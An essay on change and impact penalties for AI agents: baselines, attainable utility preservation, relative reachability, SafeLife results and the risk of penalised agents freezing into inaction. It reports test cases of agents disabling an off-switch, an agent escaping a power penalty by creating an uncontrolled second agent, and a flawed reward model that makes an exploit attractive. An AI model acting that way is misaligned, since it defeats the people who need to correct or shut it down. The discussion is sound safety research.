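The standing-still optimum implies that a barrier separates it from competent controllers. The barrier consists of half-learned movements, which incur the penalty before they earn much reward. The evidence for it in the curriculum studies is indirect, since it comes only from where training ends. Researchers could measure the barrier by scaling a competent controller's commands from zero to full size and recording the total reward, including the penalty, at each stage. If the reward falls before it rises, there is a barrier along that path, and repeating the measurement without the penalty would show whether the penalty created it.

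None of these experiments tests for a barrier between two ways of operating. In the square-wave task, the loss is the distance to the target, which has a single minimum at any moment, so CAPS's poor score is not a case of trapping. Swinging up a pole involves a physical barrier, since the cart has to build up energy before the pole can stand upright, but the goal never changes, so the task cannot reveal a late switch from one goal to another. The heating system has equipment that turns on and off, but Ahmed and colleagues report only how often it switched, not whether it switched too late. The quadruped had to follow new speeds, but the experiment did not examine whether it changed gait.

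A legged robot with two gaits would be a suitable test if each gait were better at some speeds and the movements in between were worse than both. An experimenter could train controllers with and without a smoothness penalty, then run the hysteresis sweeps described earlier on each, varying the commanded speed instead of the tilt.

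## Does penalising change make an agent safe?

In robot training, a change penalty protects the motors and steadies the controller. Some designers also hope that it will make an agent safe, because an agent tied to its present behaviour seems less likely to do something disastrous. The argument has three premises:

- Small changes are safer than large ones.
- A change penalty makes an agent's changes small.
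- An agent that stays put does little harm.

Each premise holds in some settings and fails in others, depending largely on the shape of the penalty and the choice of anchor. (Calculations in this section that name no source are original arithmetic.)

### Small changes add up

A small change is usually easier to test and reverse than a large one. But a quadratic penalty with a moving anchor limits the size of each change, not the total distance the agent moves, and as noted earlier, it favours many small changes over one large one. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 for every unit the agent moves to the right, without end, and μ = 1. The agent then moves 0.01 units at each decision. After 1,000 decisions it has moved 10 units and incurred a total penalty of 0.05, whereas a single move of 10 units would have incurred a penalty of 50.

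A defender of change penalties can reply that an overseer needs a limit on how fast the agent changes. Someone who inspects this agent every 50 decisions will never find it more than 0.5 from its position at the last inspection. That helps if the overseer compares the agent with a fixed record of acceptable behaviour, provided the harm becomes visible before it becomes irreversible. An overseer who compares it only with the previous inspection is also using a reference point that moves, and may approve all 20 changes.

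A fixed anchor does limit total change. With the same loss and penalty, the agent stops 0.01 from the anchor. A linear penalty with α above 0.01 also prevents the drift, even if the anchor moves.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) warn in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a series of AI systems could have a large impact together even if no single system does. They suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch for one problem.

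### Small steps with nowhere to stop

A strong quadratic penalty keeps each change small, but small changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose an agent starts at −0.58 on the two-well loss with μ = 100 and h = 1.6, just after the left well disappears. None of its steps is longer than 0.032, but it still reaches the right-hand well at 1.16. The loss slopes downhill the whole way, so the agent has no resting point in between.

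The agent takes nearly 300 decisions to move from the left well to the right, which gives an overseer time to intervene. But it spends about 180 of them on the first 0.2 units, when the movement is hardest to notice, and passes x = 0 after about 230. If the tilt returns to 0 before then, the agent slides back to the left well, but if the tilt returns to 0 later, the agent continues to the right well. Small steps are therefore safer than a jump only if the overseer recognises the move early.

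Stopping partway may also be worse than either staying or finishing, as when a car halts halfway through a lane change. As shown earlier, a global searcher can still cross the barrier in a single jump under a fixed charge or a weaker quadratic penalty.

### When staying put does harm

A behaviour that a designer approved under one set of conditions may become harmful when conditions change. After the sudden shift to h = 1 described earlier, an agent with μ = 2 stays in the left well permanently and loses about 2 per period. If the loss measures harm to people, the penalty prolongs that harm.

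Doing nothing can be worse still. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, imagine a driving agent that measures disruption against what would happen if it stopped acting. It might conclude that the least disruptive choice is to take its hands off the wheel. In a related example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

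The paper suggests choosing a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. A designer who can specify safe behaviour for every situation has already solved much of the problem that the penalty was meant to avoid.

### Penalising effects instead of actions

A small change in an action can have large consequences, as when someone presses a button. Researchers in AI safety have therefore proposed penalising an agent's effects on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the objective

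U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ is the penalty strength. They define impact by comparison with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Every action rearranges atoms, so they propose describing the world by millions or billions of broader variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the night-time brightness at the South Pole. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values.

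A designer could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

The two-well loss shows how this can happen. With the anchor fixed at the bottom of the left well at h = 0.5, a global searcher stays exactly at the anchor as μ falls from 10 until it reaches 0.54, then moves 1.86 units to the other side of the barrier. No value of μ produces a move of intermediate length. In a bowl, the agent would move a little further with each reduction in μ, so the designer could stop in time.

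*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these proposals, makes the same objection and adds that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not, so the designers may wrongly believe that a setting is safe.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how a low-impact AI could do anything important. In one proposal, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each limits its impact only for the case where the other is switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. When both are switched on, the laser hits. The proposal deliberately exploits the fact that small impacts can combine.

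### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world with which the penalty compares the present one, so it is the anchor. Researchers have mainly studied three:

| Baseline | How the anchor moves | Penalty for doing nothing | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | not at all | positive if the world changes by itself | the agent prevents changes it did not cause |
| Inaction (the agent never acted) | with the world only | none if the agent has never acted | the agent undoes its own work |
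| Stepwise inaction (the agent skipped its last action) | with the world and the agent | none | the agent has no reason to repair past effects |

The starting-state baseline can keep an agent inactive in a static world and can make it counteract the changes in a changing one. The two inaction baselines can keep an agent inactive in either kind of world.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a vase on a conveyor belt to illustrate the difference between the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised for every step the vase stays whole after it would have broken. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt once it has collected the reward. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised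 only once, when it takes the vase off, and gains nothing by putting it back.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to undo an effect. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Under stepwise inaction, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so closing it counts as a new change. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan over a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing for that whole period. The agent then has a reason to undo recent effects but not old ones, which people may have come to rely on.

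### Early tests in small worlds

The designer chooses how to measure distance from the baseline separately from the baseline itself. A simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, but this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages this over all states.

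The paper that introduced this measure tested it on simple grids, with 20 random seeds per setting. A score of 1 means the best behaviour and 0 means the unsafe behaviour. In the sushi restaurant task, the agent should reach a goal without taking a customer's dish off the belt. An unpenalised agent scored 0.8, but an agent using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because it removed the dish to keep the customer from eating it. On the vase task, the unpenalised agent scored 0.98, while an agent using relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline scored 0. Agents using the stepwise baseline did well on both tasks.

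A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. The researchers tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result, so none of those strengths prevented these failures. In the restaurant, the agent could reach the goal equally fast with or without interfering, so even a weak penalty determined whether it interfered.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the task reward R with

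R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the penalty strength. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after the given action. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, which can be random. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

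The researchers compared versions of AUP on five grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet moving towards a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
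| AUP, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The off-switch test explains why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage disabling the switch.

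The version that passed also had to look several steps ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, disabling it now changes the attainable value by only 1. If disabling it is instead compared with actually being shut down, the difference is 250. A version of AUP without a model of the environment did not detect the larger difference and failed the test.

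Turner and colleagues also varied the penalty strength, λ. Small values allowed side effects to return in the crate test. Above λ = 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it earned 1 but ended the episode, and the agent was penalised λ for losing its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so the total was 1 − λ. Doing nothing is then the best policy under the penalised objective, and better training would not change that. Between these extremes, the crate test had a range of safe and useful settings because the agent could take a slightly longer route that left the crate movable, whereas the two-well loss has no such middle option.

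### SafeLife

SafeLife tests side effects in larger, less predictable worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns don't affect its reward. Of these, the green ones are fragile and the yellow ones grow back at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley added a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, and raised λ gradually during training. They tested the agents on 100 levels, ten times each. The table shows the results for removing patterns in levels with random growth. It gives performance and side effects as fractions of their maximum. The yellow measure is about 0.1 even if the agent never interferes.

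| λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.5, the penalty slightly reduced damage to the green patterns but made the agent destroy most of the yellow ones, because each new yellow cell counted as a change from the starting state. At λ = 1.5, the agent caused almost no side effects but also did almost no work. A designer who measured only the green cells would have concluded that raising the penalty made the agent steadily safer.

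The trade-off was milder in levels without random growth. When the agent had to create patterns, λ = 1 reduced green side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 and performance from 0.48 to 0.42. When it only had to find the exit through moving patterns, λ = 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing green side effects. That task was hard even without a penalty, since the agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops.

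*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on the same kind of levels. The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. Most comparisons covered four sets of levels with three to five seeds each. With random growth, AUP earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects, while an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing.

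AUP did less well elsewhere. It left three quarters of the side effects on a pattern-removal task and 63% on a level type with more green cells, where it also earned less reward. Results also varied with the random choice of levels. On one task, AUP left 28% of the side effects in the main comparison and just over half in a separate parameter sweep with the same settings. The researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the figures do not measure how well the agents avoid side effects on new ones.

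In that sweep, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues explain that when side effects are penalised too heavily, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. If so, the order of training caused the freezing, but standing still may also have become the best policy. The test described for robots, which starts from a competent agent at the full penalty, would help distinguish these explanations.

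### Later work

The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises an effect only once and does not penalise inaction. Unlike AUP, the method aims to penalise only harmful effects, so it needs a way to tell them from harmless ones.

*RLVP* (2026) penalises rule-breaking rather than change itself, but reports a similar collapse into inaction. Agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, had a success rate of zero on every seed. The paper calls this the "inaction trap", although with no task reward the agent has nothing to gain by acting. Agents consistently combined high success with few violations only when the task reward drove the learning and training also included a reward for following the rules, examples of compliant behaviour and a gradually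 changing penalty.

### The case for holding an agent back

Defenders of impact penalties accept that the agent's objective may be wrong. Turner and colleagues describe design as a repeated game in which people give an agent a reward function, observe the result and correct the mistakes. An agent that goes to the wrong place wastes one round, but one that breaks expensive equipment may make the correction useless. On this view, the designer sets λ according to how wrong they think the reward might be. A penalty that keeps the agent away from an option its reward function favours is then working as intended.

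*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) makes this more formal with a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Preserving options is useful because the agent will later learn which ones matter.

Naiff and Goel add that it is worse for an impact measure to underestimate an action's impact than to overestimate it. An underestimate could permit a catastrophe, while an overestimate mostly makes the agent less useful. They also expect people to agree more readily on how large an impact is than on how good it is. For example, two people who disagree about whether one country should invade another can agree that an invasion has a large impact.

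These arguments are strongest when inaction is harmless. If the agent is driving a car, overestimating the impact of steering makes it less safe as well as less useful. An impact measure can also have loopholes. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent penalised for gaining power could create a second agent outside its control, whose power the measure does not count.

### Telling protection from trapping

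A change penalty can protect an agent from a bad option or trap it in a bad position, and the agent can behave the same way in both cases. It stays put even though its objective rates another action more highly. Whether the penalty is protecting or trapping the agent depends on whether the objective is right about that action, and we can't tell that from the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the objective rates a new action as better by 1 per period, and after 50 periods people will check whether the objective is right. If it is right, waiting loses 50. If it is wrong, switching causes irreversible harm of 500. Waiting is then better unless the objective is more than 91% likely to be right. If the check comes after five periods, the threshold rises to 99%. If nobody ever checks, the loss from waiting keeps growing for as long as the advantage lasts, and the penalty may eventually do more harm than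 the mistake it guards against.

A designer therefore needs to estimate how likely the objective is to be wrong and how much irreversible harm could follow, and to set a date by which someone will check. That person must also be able to change the penalty, because keeping it at full strength after people have confirmed that the new action is safe no longer protects anyone.

The designer also needs to know which mistakes the penalty would block. Suppose the penalty for any change is fixed at 5, one option is a real improvement of 3, and another is an exploit that a flawed reward model overrates by 10. The agent rejects the improvement and adopts the exploit. Armstrong and Levinstein propose an upper bound on u, so that no apparent success can outweigh an unlimited penalty. If the bound limited gains to 4, the agent would reject both the exploit and the improvement.

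Finally, the designer has to know what the anchored behaviour does under current conditions, not only under those in which it passed its tests. The grid experiments used a performance score, hidden from the agent, that distinguished a safe and useful agent from an idle one. Outside a laboratory, someone has to measure performance independently of the agent's objective, and keep measuring it after conditions change.
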